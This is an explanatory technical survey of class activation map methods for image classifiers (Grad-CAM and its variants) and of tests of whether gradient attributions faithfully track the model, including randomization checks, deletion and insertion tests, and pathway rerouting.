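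Comparing the two methods required variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling, because with it the heatmaps would have been identical. The comparison covered photographs of 20 kinds of objects and measured the distance from each heatmap to the locations the network used. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's was always 0, but this isn't an experimental result, because the proof makes its heatmap the correct answer by definition.

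For one photograph, they also show the twelve maps, out of 512, that contributed most to each heatmap. Ten of the twelve were the same. If that is typical, averaging damages the top of a ranking less than the shape of a heatmap, but one photograph isn't enough to show whether it is typical.

Grad-CAM outlined objects slightly better than HiResCAM. Its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% on the ResNet variant, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM, and paid raters found its highlights larger and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap is the wrong test for an explanation, because a network may recognize a train by the tracks, and a correct heatmap would then highlight the tracks instead of the train. This good argument also applies to the localization results that originally supported Grad-CAM.

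LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 to locate objects, also works position by position, but it sets negative gradients to zero first:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ReLU(g_k(i, j)) ).

For the map above this gives [3, 0; 0, 0], a total of 3 instead of 2. LayerCAM therefore changes both the heatmap and any ranking based on its totals. It overstates the contribution of maps whose gradients have mixed signs, and it gives a map that only lowers the score the same zero as an irrelevant map.

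### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ dates from 2017 and keeps one weight per map. Its purpose was to improve heatmaps for pictures with several objects of the same class, where a plain average can treat positions of unequal importance alike. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, reduce the formula that most implementations use to

w_k = Σ_{i,j} β_k(i, j) · ReLU(g_k(i, j)), with β_k(i, j) = 1 / (2 + g_k(i, j) · Σ A_k),

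where β is set to zero wherever the gradient is zero. For the map in the averaging example, β at the first position is 1/(2 + 4), so the weight is 1/6 instead of 0.

Lerma and Lucas find serious faults in the derivation. The values of β must make the weighted maps add up to the class score, which gives one equation per class and one unknown per position of every map, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation gets a single solution by differentiating the equation with β held constant, although β depends on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides with α held constant, which gives α = 2x instead of α = x.

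When Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 photographs through VGG-16, β was nearly always close to 1/2, because the second term in the denominator was small. For one photograph, most values of β lay between 0.48 and 0.53. If β is always 1/2, the weight is half the sum of the positive gradients.

They also found isolated values as extreme as −1,398,101 where the denominator was close to zero, and they call the calculation numerically unstable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly warns that ratios of derivatives can make a Grad-CAM++ heatmap change abruptly. However, the formula above is less prone to this instability when the maps are taken after a ReLU. Their activations can't be negative, so the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and there the formula multiplies β by zero.

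Lerma and Lucas tested where Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM comes from. They multiplied 4,219 photographs by their heatmaps, so that only the highlighted regions stayed bright, and compared the probabilities of the correct class. With heatmaps computed from logits, the geometric mean of the probabilities was 24% higher for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM, and 16% higher for a version of Grad-CAM that ignores negative gradients. With heatmaps computed from probabilities, the figures were 27% and 25%. Most of the gain therefore comes from ignoring negative gradients.

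This may help a heatmap, but it harms a ranking. No weight can fall below zero, so maps that count against the class tie with irrelevant ones at the bottom. A map with strong gradients of both signs moves up. In the three-map example, A1 still gets zero because all its gradients are zero, and no weighting can change that.

### XGrad-CAM

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) look for weights that come close to satisfying two axioms. Sensitivity requires that a map's weight times its total activation equal the fall in the class score when the map is set to zero. This is stricter than the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires only a nonzero attribution. Conservation requires that the products of weight and total activation, summed over all maps, equal the class score. When maps interact, the effects of removing each one alone may not add up to the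 class score, in which case no weights satisfy both axioms exactly.

In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, they show that

y = Σ_k Σ_{i,j} A_k(i, j) · g_k(i, j) + ε,

where ε adds up the biases of all later layers, each multiplied by the gradient at its unit. If one ignores ε, and also ignores how removing one map changes the gradients at the others, the solution is

w_k = Σ_{i,j} (A_k(i, j) / Σ A_k) · g_k(i, j).

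This is also an average gradient, but it weights each position in proportion to its activation. For the map in the averaging example, the weighted average is ¾·1 + ¼·(−1) = 0.5. Multiplying this by the total activation of 4 gives 2, the correct effect.

In XGrad-CAM, a map's weight times its total activation always equals its gradient × activation, so sorting by that product gives the same ranking as HiResCAM. Sorting by the weights alone gives a different order, because they measure an effect per unit of activation. In the three-map example, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, the same as Grad-CAM's, while the products are 0, 2 and 1.5. The heatmap also changes, but only because each map is brightened or dimmed as a whole. In the averaging example, the map contributes 0.5·A = [1.5, 0.5; 0, 0], which still brightens the position that lowers the score.

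The terms that Fu and colleagues ignore include the effect of saturation. In the three-map example, gradient × activation adds up to 3.5, but the score is 6.5. The missing 3 is the constant in min(s1, 3), which is also the whole effect of A1. On 1,000 images, the ignored terms were small on average in the last layers of five networks, but ε was large in shallow layers. The last-layer result is weak evidence about saturation in Inception V3 and ResNet-101, because only average pooling and a linear layer follow their last maps. The results for AlexNet and the two VGG networks are better evidence that saturation is usually mild late in a network.

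### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Repairing saturation requires information beyond the current activations. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) gets it by adding up gradients along a path and builds the result into the Grad-CAM weights. Two other methods use no gradients and instead run the network again for each feature map.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, object to gradients because they can vanish through saturation, and because of what they call false confidence, meaning that a map with a higher weight can contribute less. In their example, three maps have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they kept only the region of the picture where one map was active, the map with the highest weight raised the class score least. Score-CAM turns this check into the weight itself:

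1. Run the network on the picture and store the maps of the chosen layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the picture by each rescaled map, run the network on the result, and record the logit of the class.
4. Apply softmax across the maps' logits to get positive weights that add up to 1, and use these in place of the Grad-CAM weights.

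(The published algorithm also subtracts the logit of a baseline picture, but softmax cancels anything subtracted from every logit.)

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this takes 512 forward passes in addition to the first. Each one runs through the whole network because the input image changes, whereas ablating the same maps takes about as much computation as four full passes.

Score-CAM changes both the ranking and the heatmap, but its weights depend on what the picture shows where a map is active rather than on how the network uses the map. If one map raises the "dog" score and another lowers it, but both are active in the same pattern over the dog's face, they get the same weight. The false-confidence example has the same weakness, because it judges a map's weight by the effect of a region of the picture.

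A picture that is black except for a soft-edged patch is also unlike anything in the training data, so a low logit may mean either that the patch holds little evidence for the class or that the network handles such pictures badly.

Wang and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the highlighted half of the pixels. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. It rose for 30.6% of the photographs with Score-CAM and 19.6% with Grad-CAM. The test resembles how Score-CAM computes its weights, so it probably favors that method. It also does not directly evaluate the order of the maps.

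Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy published in 2020, removes the map instead of masking the picture. If y_k is the class score with map k set to zero, the weight is

w_k = (y − y_k) / y.

In the three-map example, the weights are 3/6.5, 2/6.5 and 1.5/6.5, or about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. A1 ranks first, so this method repairs saturation. It performs the ablation whose effect the other scores estimate, so agreement with ablation can't count as evidence for it. Dividing by y keeps the order the same if y is positive but reverses it if y is negative, as a logit can be.

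Ablation-CAM avoids masked images but has the usual weaknesses of ablation. The later layers may receive activations unlike any in training, and the method still misses maps that duplicate each other.

Another problem is that its heatmap counts a map's activation twice. The effect of removing a map already reflects how active the map is, and the heatmap multiplies that effect by the activations. Removing A1 has twice the effect of removing A3, but A1 adds four times as much to the heatmap in total.

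### A network that can't use the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which it is known in advance that some pixels don't matter. They removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16, leaving final maps of 14×14, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of those maps to the next layer. The five remaining rows still depend on much of the picture, because each final activation depends on a wide area of pixels. But the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, can't affect the output. The trained network's top-five accuracy on ImageNet's validation images was 87.0%, only slightly below the 90.4% of a network without the restriction.

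They then made two sets of 100 pictures. Each picture shows two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly in the unused strip. In one set, each picture places about the top three quarters of one real photograph above the bottom quarter of another. An image generator produced the other set. They scored each heatmap by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip by the same quantity for the whole heatmap. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%.

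| Method | Combined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM use no gradients but do barely better than Grad-CAM, while HiResCAM uses the ordinary gradient and produces no false highlights. The false highlights therefore come from applying one weight to a whole map. A map that gets a high weight because of the animal at the top also highlights the animal at the bottom.

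Averaging the gradient over positions can distort a ranking. For example, two maps could be [2, 2; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 2, 2], both with gradient [1, 1; 0, 0] because the bottom row doesn't affect the score. Grad-CAM gives both maps a weight of 0.5, although removing the first lowers the score by 4 and removing the second changes nothing. Gradient × activation, summed over positions, gives the correct values of 4 and 0.

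HiResCAM's heatmap is also wrong, because it is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% has no effect. The gradient is correctly zero in the bottom nine rows of the maps, but enlarging the map to picture size treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels it covers. The position-by-position products are therefore reliable for the layer but less reliable for pixels.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about untrained networks. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, and the linear layer ignores the lower half of the maps. All other weights are random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position (i, j) satisfies

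E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖.

Here the maps are h×w before pooling and h′×w′ after. The norm ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch that the filters cover at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black, whether or not the output depends on the patch.

With random weights, the sum of weighted maps at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM's formula allows false highlights, but the experiment on the trained network is better evidence that they occur. Neither result applies to the last layer of a network with global average pooling, because the pooling gives every position in a map the same weight and so can't ignore the lower half.

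### Maps that rank highly for several classes

A ranking can be accurate for each class and still fail to explain why the network chose one class over another. If a map that detects fur raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally, it can come first for both. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, try to remove such shared evidence from the gradient. For the class of interest u, they find the three classes that the network most often confuses with it on validation images. Let γ_u be the gradient of the logit for u with respect to all activations in the layer, and γ̄ the mean gradient for the three other classes. They subtract the part of γ_u that points along γ̄:

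γ⊥ = γ_u − (⟨γ_u, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) · γ̄,

where ⟨γ_u, γ̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. They then weight the maps with γ⊥ instead of γ_u, which changes both the ranking and the heatmap.

Suppose three maps detect fur, pointed ears and a long snout, each with a total activation of 1. Let the gradient be (2, 1, 0) for "cat" and (2, 0, 1) for "dog", the only comparison class. The plain gradient ranks fur first for both. CASE subtracts the part of the "cat" gradient shared with "dog", which is 4/5 of (2, 0, 1). This leaves γ⊥ = (0.4, 1, −0.8), so the ears come first for "cat". The gradient of the difference between the two logits is (0, 1, −1), which gives the same order. It scores the fur map zero because that map has no effect on the choice between the two classes, whereas CASE gives it 0.4. The difference is also easier to interpret than γ⊥ because it is the gradient of an actual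 output.

Williamson and colleagues tested whether heatmaps distinguish classes by making two for each photograph, one for its most probable class and one for its second most probable class. They measured how much the brightest 5% of pixels in the two heatmaps overlapped, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. The table gives the p-values for networks trained on ImageNet.

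| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

CASE is the only method that passes on all four networks. But a method can pass the test even if the difference between its two heatmaps is meaningless. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5% and pass easily. A large overlap can also be correct, since the evidence for two breeds of terrier may well lie in the same place.

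A second test partly guards against meaningless differences. Williamson and colleagues removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the network's confidence fell. On ResNet it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, and on VGG by 0.132 and 0.133, so CASE performed about as well as Grad-CAM. LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better on VGG, at 0.154 and 0.147. This is understandable because CASE is designed to downplay evidence shared by several classes, and removing that evidence can also reduce confidence.

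All the methods passed on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues attribute this to sparse and selective maps in its final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 are active for a typical class. A simpler explanation is that this layer produces only 32 maps. DenseNet-201 joins them to 1,888 earlier maps before classifying, so a heatmap made from the 32 leaves out most of what the classifier uses. When the researchers instead used the normalization layer after the join, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed.

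### Errors of the gradient and errors of the summary

For any one map, the two kinds of error can be measured separately. Let D_k be the fall in the score when map k is set to zero. The error of the Grad-CAM weight times the total activation then splits into two parts:

D_k − α_k·Σ A_k = (D_k − Σ A_k·g_k) + (Σ A_k·g_k − α_k·Σ A_k).

The first bracket is the error from the gradient itself, and the second is the error from averaging it. They are 3 and 0 for A1 in the three-map example, and 0 and 2 for the map whose average gradient is zero. Anyone with the activations and gradients can compute the second bracket without extra passes to check whether averaging matters in a given layer, but computing the first requires ablating the map.

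*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) divides what a first-order estimate leaves out into effects of single features and interactions between features. When only one map changes, the only interactions that affect D_k are those among that map's own activations. Interactions with other maps matter when one divides the credit for the whole score.

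| Method | Ranking of maps | Heatmap | Error it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | changes; no map scores below zero | changes the brightness of whole maps | neither reliably |
| XGrad-CAM | weight × activation gives the gradient × activation order | changes the brightness of whole maps | averaging, for a map's total |
| HiResCAM | totals give the gradient × activation order | changes position by position | averaging |
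| LayerCAM | changes; no map scores below zero | changes position by position | averaging, but drops negative evidence |
| Score-CAM | changes; ranks regions of the picture | changes the brightness of whole maps | avoids gradients, but doesn't measure the map's own effect |
| Ablation-CAM | becomes the ablation order | changes the brightness of whole maps | saturation |
| CASE | changes with the comparison classes | changes with the comparison classes | neither; changes the question |

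Shared evidence, which CASE addresses, is an error of neither kind, because fur really does raise the score for "cat".

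## 2017 to 2026: tests of whether gradient attribution tracks the model

The small examples so far have a known right answer because each function fits on one line. Nobody knows the right answer for a trained network, so people tend to judge an attribution by whether it looks sensible. From 2017 on, researchers developed tests to replace this judgment, and some methods that produce convincing pictures failed them.

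### Why a plausible picture is no evidence

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps for an Inception V3 network trained on ImageNet with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network or training data. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output. The outline of a bird in a heatmap therefore does not by itself show that the network recognized the bird by its shape, because an edge detector draws the same outline without using the network.

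A viewer can only compare a heatmap with their own idea of how to recognize a bird, which the network may not share.

A ranking of feature maps can also look plausible without tracking the model. Suppose the top maps for a photograph of a Labrador come with pictures of fur and floppy ears. A list of the most active maps would look just as good, because most maps that are strongly active on this photograph probably detect something doglike. But when Dhamdhere and colleagues tested activation alone on photographs, its correlation with the effect of ablation was only 0.07.

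### Gradients that come to resemble noise

The gradient itself may be a poor guide, even before anyone reduces it to one number per map. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied why very deep networks train so much better with skip connections. They built networks that map one number to another, with random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changes gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, the gradients are what they call "shattered". They look like white noise, and the slope at one input doesn't help predict the slope at the next.

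They also prove how quickly this happens as networks get deeper. Take a unit with L layers between it and the output, and compare its output-to-activation gradient on two different inputs. Over random draws of the weights, the correlation between the two gradients is

correlation = 1/2^L.

The gradient is a sum over paths to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that they turn on the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that any two inputs turn on a quarter of them in common. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other. A path is shared only if its unit in each of the L layers is on for both inputs, so the correlation between the two gradients is (1/2)^L, or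 1/1,024 with ten layers.

With skip connections and batch normalization, the correlation declines more slowly, roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For a network with 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of about 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each block's output by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection. Without skip connections, the correlation at that depth is indistinguishable from zero.

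These results describe networks at the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but leave open how much it matters then. The assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated pictures better than two pictures of cats. If two pictures shared 90% of their active units in a network with ten layers, the same reasoning would give a correlation of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The theorem therefore doesn't show how noisy a trained classifier's gradients are.

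Rankings of VGG-16's early feature maps may be less reliable than rankings of its last ones, because 14 layers of ReLUs lie between the first maps and the logits, compared with only two above the last maps. Averaging gradients over images can make the rankings even less reliable. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average gradient over a batch shrank relative to its spread as networks got deeper, and much faster without skip connections. In the early layers of a deep network, a class gradient like the one Lo and colleagues defined could mostly cancel out.

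A shattered gradient is the correct slope at the point where it is computed, but the slope changes within a very short distance, so it is a poor estimate of how setting a map to zero would affect the output.

### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a heatmap explains what a network has learned, it should at least change when that learning is destroyed. They computed heatmaps for the trained Inception V3, then replaced its weights with random numbers block by block, from the output toward the input, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. After 17 steps, the whole network was random. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

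The plain pixel gradient and Grad-CAM both passed, because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backprop failed, because its images hardly changed however much of the network was random. It alters the backward pass by also setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which makes the images sharp. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a Guided Backprop image, failed too.

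Grad-CAM passed less clearly than this summary suggests. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps in several ways, and on one measure of visual similarity, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did. This measure may not suit Grad-CAM, because its heatmaps are so coarse and smooth that even unrelated ones can look alike.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, randomizing just the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, the correlation stayed well above zero, and the outline of the bird remained visible after they had randomized several blocks. The outline comes from the input, because multiplying a picture by random numbers gives large products where the picture has large values and zeros where it is black.

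Gradient × activation for feature maps has the same weakness. Suppose one map sums to 10 and another to 0.1, and each sum is multiplied by a random gradient between −1 and 1. The first map's product will have the larger absolute value 99.5% of the time. A ranking that uses absolute values, such as the Taylor criterion, could therefore look stable under randomization just because some maps are much more active than others. A signed ranking would not, because the first map would rank first half the time and last the other half.

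Edges can appear even without this multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues work out the case of a single 3×3 filter w followed by a ReLU, with the output equal to the sum of the resulting map. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂y/∂x(i, j) = Σ_{k,l} a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l),

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. (The indexing follows their paper.) In an even region of the picture, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of on and off changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge shows up for almost any filter, including a random one.

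### Randomizing the labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of two datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and trained networks on them to over 95% accuracy on the training images. Such a network has memorized its answers and does no better than guessing on new images. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

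The plain gradients changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM heatmaps became more fragmented. Guided Backprop's pictures changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Gradient × input and integrated gradients mostly changed in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake these pictures for legitimate explanations.

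### What critics of the tests found

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the result of the weight test depends on the pictures used. They built tasks in which each picture contains two things, such as a shape and a digit, and only one determines the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed on these tasks, producing heatmaps that highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object is often also where most of the edges are, so heatmaps for trained and random networks may both highlight it.

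Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop. This conclusion seems too strong. Their result shows that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. But in the original test on ImageNet photographs, which are closer to what most people want to explain, the pictures it produced barely depended on the network's weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raise two other objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, meaningless heatmaps made of noise easily score well, because noise doesn't resemble other noise. Second, randomizing from the output down leaves the activations in lower layers unchanged, and a feature map with large activations is likely to contribute strongly to the output even through random weights. A correct explanation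 of the randomized network should then partly resemble the explanation of the original network, so a method can score worse because its explanation is correct.

Both objections apply to rankings of maps. A ranking drawn at random each time would pass the test perfectly. In networks with only average pooling and a linear layer after the last maps, Grad-CAM's weights are the classifier's weights divided by a constant, so they pass by construction. The test also makes sense only for the layers above the maps. Randomizing the filters that produce the maps changes what each map detects, so there is no reason to expect its old and new ranks to match.

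The tests are therefore useful for rejecting methods but not for choosing among those that pass. Adebayo and colleagues present them as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks.

### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

Testing one method at a time doesn't show whether a better method could avoid the failures. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) use three assumptions to prove a limit on a family of methods that includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides credit by averaging over subsets of features.

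The attribution must be complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. It must also be linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The class of possible models must contain functions that bend near the input while keeping their values elsewhere, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

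Under these assumptions, any rule that uses a feature's score to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input does no better than guessing in the worst case over the possible models.

The three-map example shows why. Completeness and linearity together force the score of a separate term to equal its change between the baseline and the actual value. With s1 = 4 and a baseline of zero, consider three possible versions of the first term:

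| Term for A1 | Value at s1 = 0 | Value at s1 = 4 | Attribution | Slope at s1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(s1, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.75·s1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| min(s1, 7 − s1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Every complete and linear method gives A1 a score of 3 in all three cases, so you can't tell from the score alone how making A1 slightly more active would affect the output. It would leave the output unchanged in the first case, raise it in the second and lower it in the third.

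Such scores therefore can't be used to determine, for example, whether a bit more of a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to the feature at all near a given input. They can still be useful, since in all three cases the output drops by exactly 3 when A1 goes to zero. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores of ordinary trained networks are usually uninformative. Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating precisely what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs.

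The theorem is about input features, but the argument carries over to hidden maps if one treats the layer as the input to the rest of the network. It also holds for conductance, where the activations follow a curve instead of a straight line, because a term that depends on only one map still changes by the difference between its end values. The argument fails for a last layer followed only by average pooling and a linear classifier. The rest of the network is then linear, so a map's contribution determines the output's slope with respect to that map, as long as the map is active.

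The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient gives the correct slope in all three cases but doesn't show that removing A1 lowers the output by 3 each time. The theorem thus formalizes the difference between sensitivity and contribution, and no single number per map can reliably measure both.

### Two maps that can replace each other

Running the model repeatedly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, usually means ablation. It has a blind spot of its own when maps can stand in for each other. Let

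y = min(s1 + s2, 3), with s1 = s2 = 4.

This is the earlier example of a capped sum, with two feature maps in place of the two inputs. Either map alone keeps the output at 3. As both maps increase from zero along the path, their sum reaches the cap 3/8 of the way, so each map gets an attribution of 4 × 3/8 = 1.5.

| Map | Gradient × activation | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it after the other | Path integration |
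|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

Gradient × activation and single ablation agree perfectly here, yet both miss the two maps that produce the entire output. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2016 and 2018 correlations with ablation, since even a correlation of 1 would not rule out errors shared by the score and the test.

The 1.5 is also the average of the effects of removing a map first and removing it second, but path integration doesn't always match this average. With s1 = 6 and s2 = 2, path integration gives 2.25 and 0.75, while averaging over the two orders gives 2 and 1. Both pairs add up to 3, but none of these values is the effect of a single removal of its map.

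Removing maps in pairs would expose this kind of redundancy. A layer of 512 maps has 130,816 pairs, so testing them all is feasible for the last layer on a few images but not for every layer. This test would also miss redundancy among three maps that can replace one another. Removing maps cumulatively, as Lo and colleagues did, is more practical, but the result depends on the order of removal.

### Deletion and insertion

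Researchers usually test heatmaps by removing pixels rather than feature maps. In a deletion test, they remove pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and record the class probability after each step. In an insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred picture and restore the pixels in the same order. The area under each probability curve (AUC) is the average probability over the test. A good ranking should have a low deletion AUC, because removing the top pixels quickly lowers the probability, and a high insertion AUC, because restoring them quickly raises it.

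According to *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), researchers typically replace pixels with zeros in deletion tests and with a blurred copy of the picture in insertion tests. The choice is important because, as with Score-CAM's masked pictures, a drop in probability may come from the damage to the picture rather than from the missing evidence. Removing pixels in random order as a control gives a rough idea of how much the damage alone lowers the probability.

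Two papers from 2026 show how much the outcome can vary. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognize 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained one of similar size and design to recognize diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Both tests used 200 images, except that the random control in the plant study used 50.

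| Network | Order of pixels | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs | random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Plant diseases | Grad-CAM | 0.356 | 0.932 |
| Plant diseases | Grad-CAM++ | 0.340 | 0.925 |
| Plant diseases | random | 0.225 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly beats random order on both the insertion and deletion tests. For plant diseases, it is slightly better than random order on insertion but clearly worse on deletion.

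Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the picture and the evidence is spread across it, so the network doesn't depend on any one region. This is plausible and fits the two random controls, which have nearly the same deletion AUC although the Grad-CAM figures differ by a factor of four. But spread-out evidence alone would make Grad-CAM no worse than random order. The rest of the gap probably comes from the kind of damage. Random deletion blurs specks all over the leaf and so spoils its texture everywhere, while Grad-CAM's order removes one compact region. A fairer control would remove a region of the same shape from elsewhere, for example by using another picture's heatmap.

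Mandal and colleagues decide that two measures are more informative for leaves, insertion and the loss of confidence when the heatmap masks the picture. They write that both favor the heatmaps over the control, but they report no control result for the loss of confidence, and the margin on insertion is only 0.03. Preferring the more favorable test after seeing both results also weakens the evidence. Their conclusion that the network relies on diseased tissue has much less support than the corresponding claim about hands.

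Both networks passed the weight-randomization test. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps became nearly uniform when the researchers randomized the final stage and the classifier. The plant network's heatmaps evidently depended on the learned weights, yet they still did worse than random order on the deletion test.

### Pathway rerouting

A high insertion score can also be misleading because the network may recognize a partial picture in a different way from the full one. Suppose a picture has three regions, a, b and c, each with the value 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, and the class score is

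y = max(2a, 3·min(b, c)).

On the full picture the score is 3, all of it from b and c together, and hiding a changes nothing. But the order that does best on the insertion test starts with a, the one unused region. Adding the regions in that order gives scores of 2, 2 and 3, which total 7, while starting with b and c gives 0, 3 and 3, which total 6.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting and test for it by removing feature maps. For each image, they look for the maps in the last convolutional block that support the prediction on the full picture. They set to zero the map whose removal lowers the class probability most, then the map that lowers it most in addition, and so on until the probability is at most half its original value. Then they run the insertion test with these maps switched off throughout, and compute

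ρ = (insertion AUC with the maps removed) / (insertion AUC of the intact network).

If ρ is near 1, the highlighted pixels produce the class score without the maps that normally support it, which indicates rerouting. The table gives the results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two rows are for heatmaps that Zhang and McMillan optimized directly for the insertion test. For the constrained version, they blocked any optimization step that would push activations further from their values on the full photograph.

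| Heatmap | Insertion AUC, VGG-16 | ρ, VGG-16 | Insertion AUC, ResNet-50 | ρ, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.350 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| Optimized for insertion | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimized with constraint | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

The heatmaps optimized without the constraint have by far the best insertion scores, but removing the maps leaves about 80% of the score. They also do worse than Grad-CAM on deletion. When Zhang and McMillan applied the same optimization to a black picture, the convolutional networks output the requested class in at least 92.8% of attempts, so the optimization can create evidence where the picture contains none. The failure is therefore in the heatmaps optimized for the test, not in Grad-CAM, which lost more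 than half of its score.

When Zhang and McMillan removed the same number of maps from VGG-16 at random as a control, Grad-CAM kept 99.4% of its insertion score. The loss therefore comes from which maps are removed, not how many.

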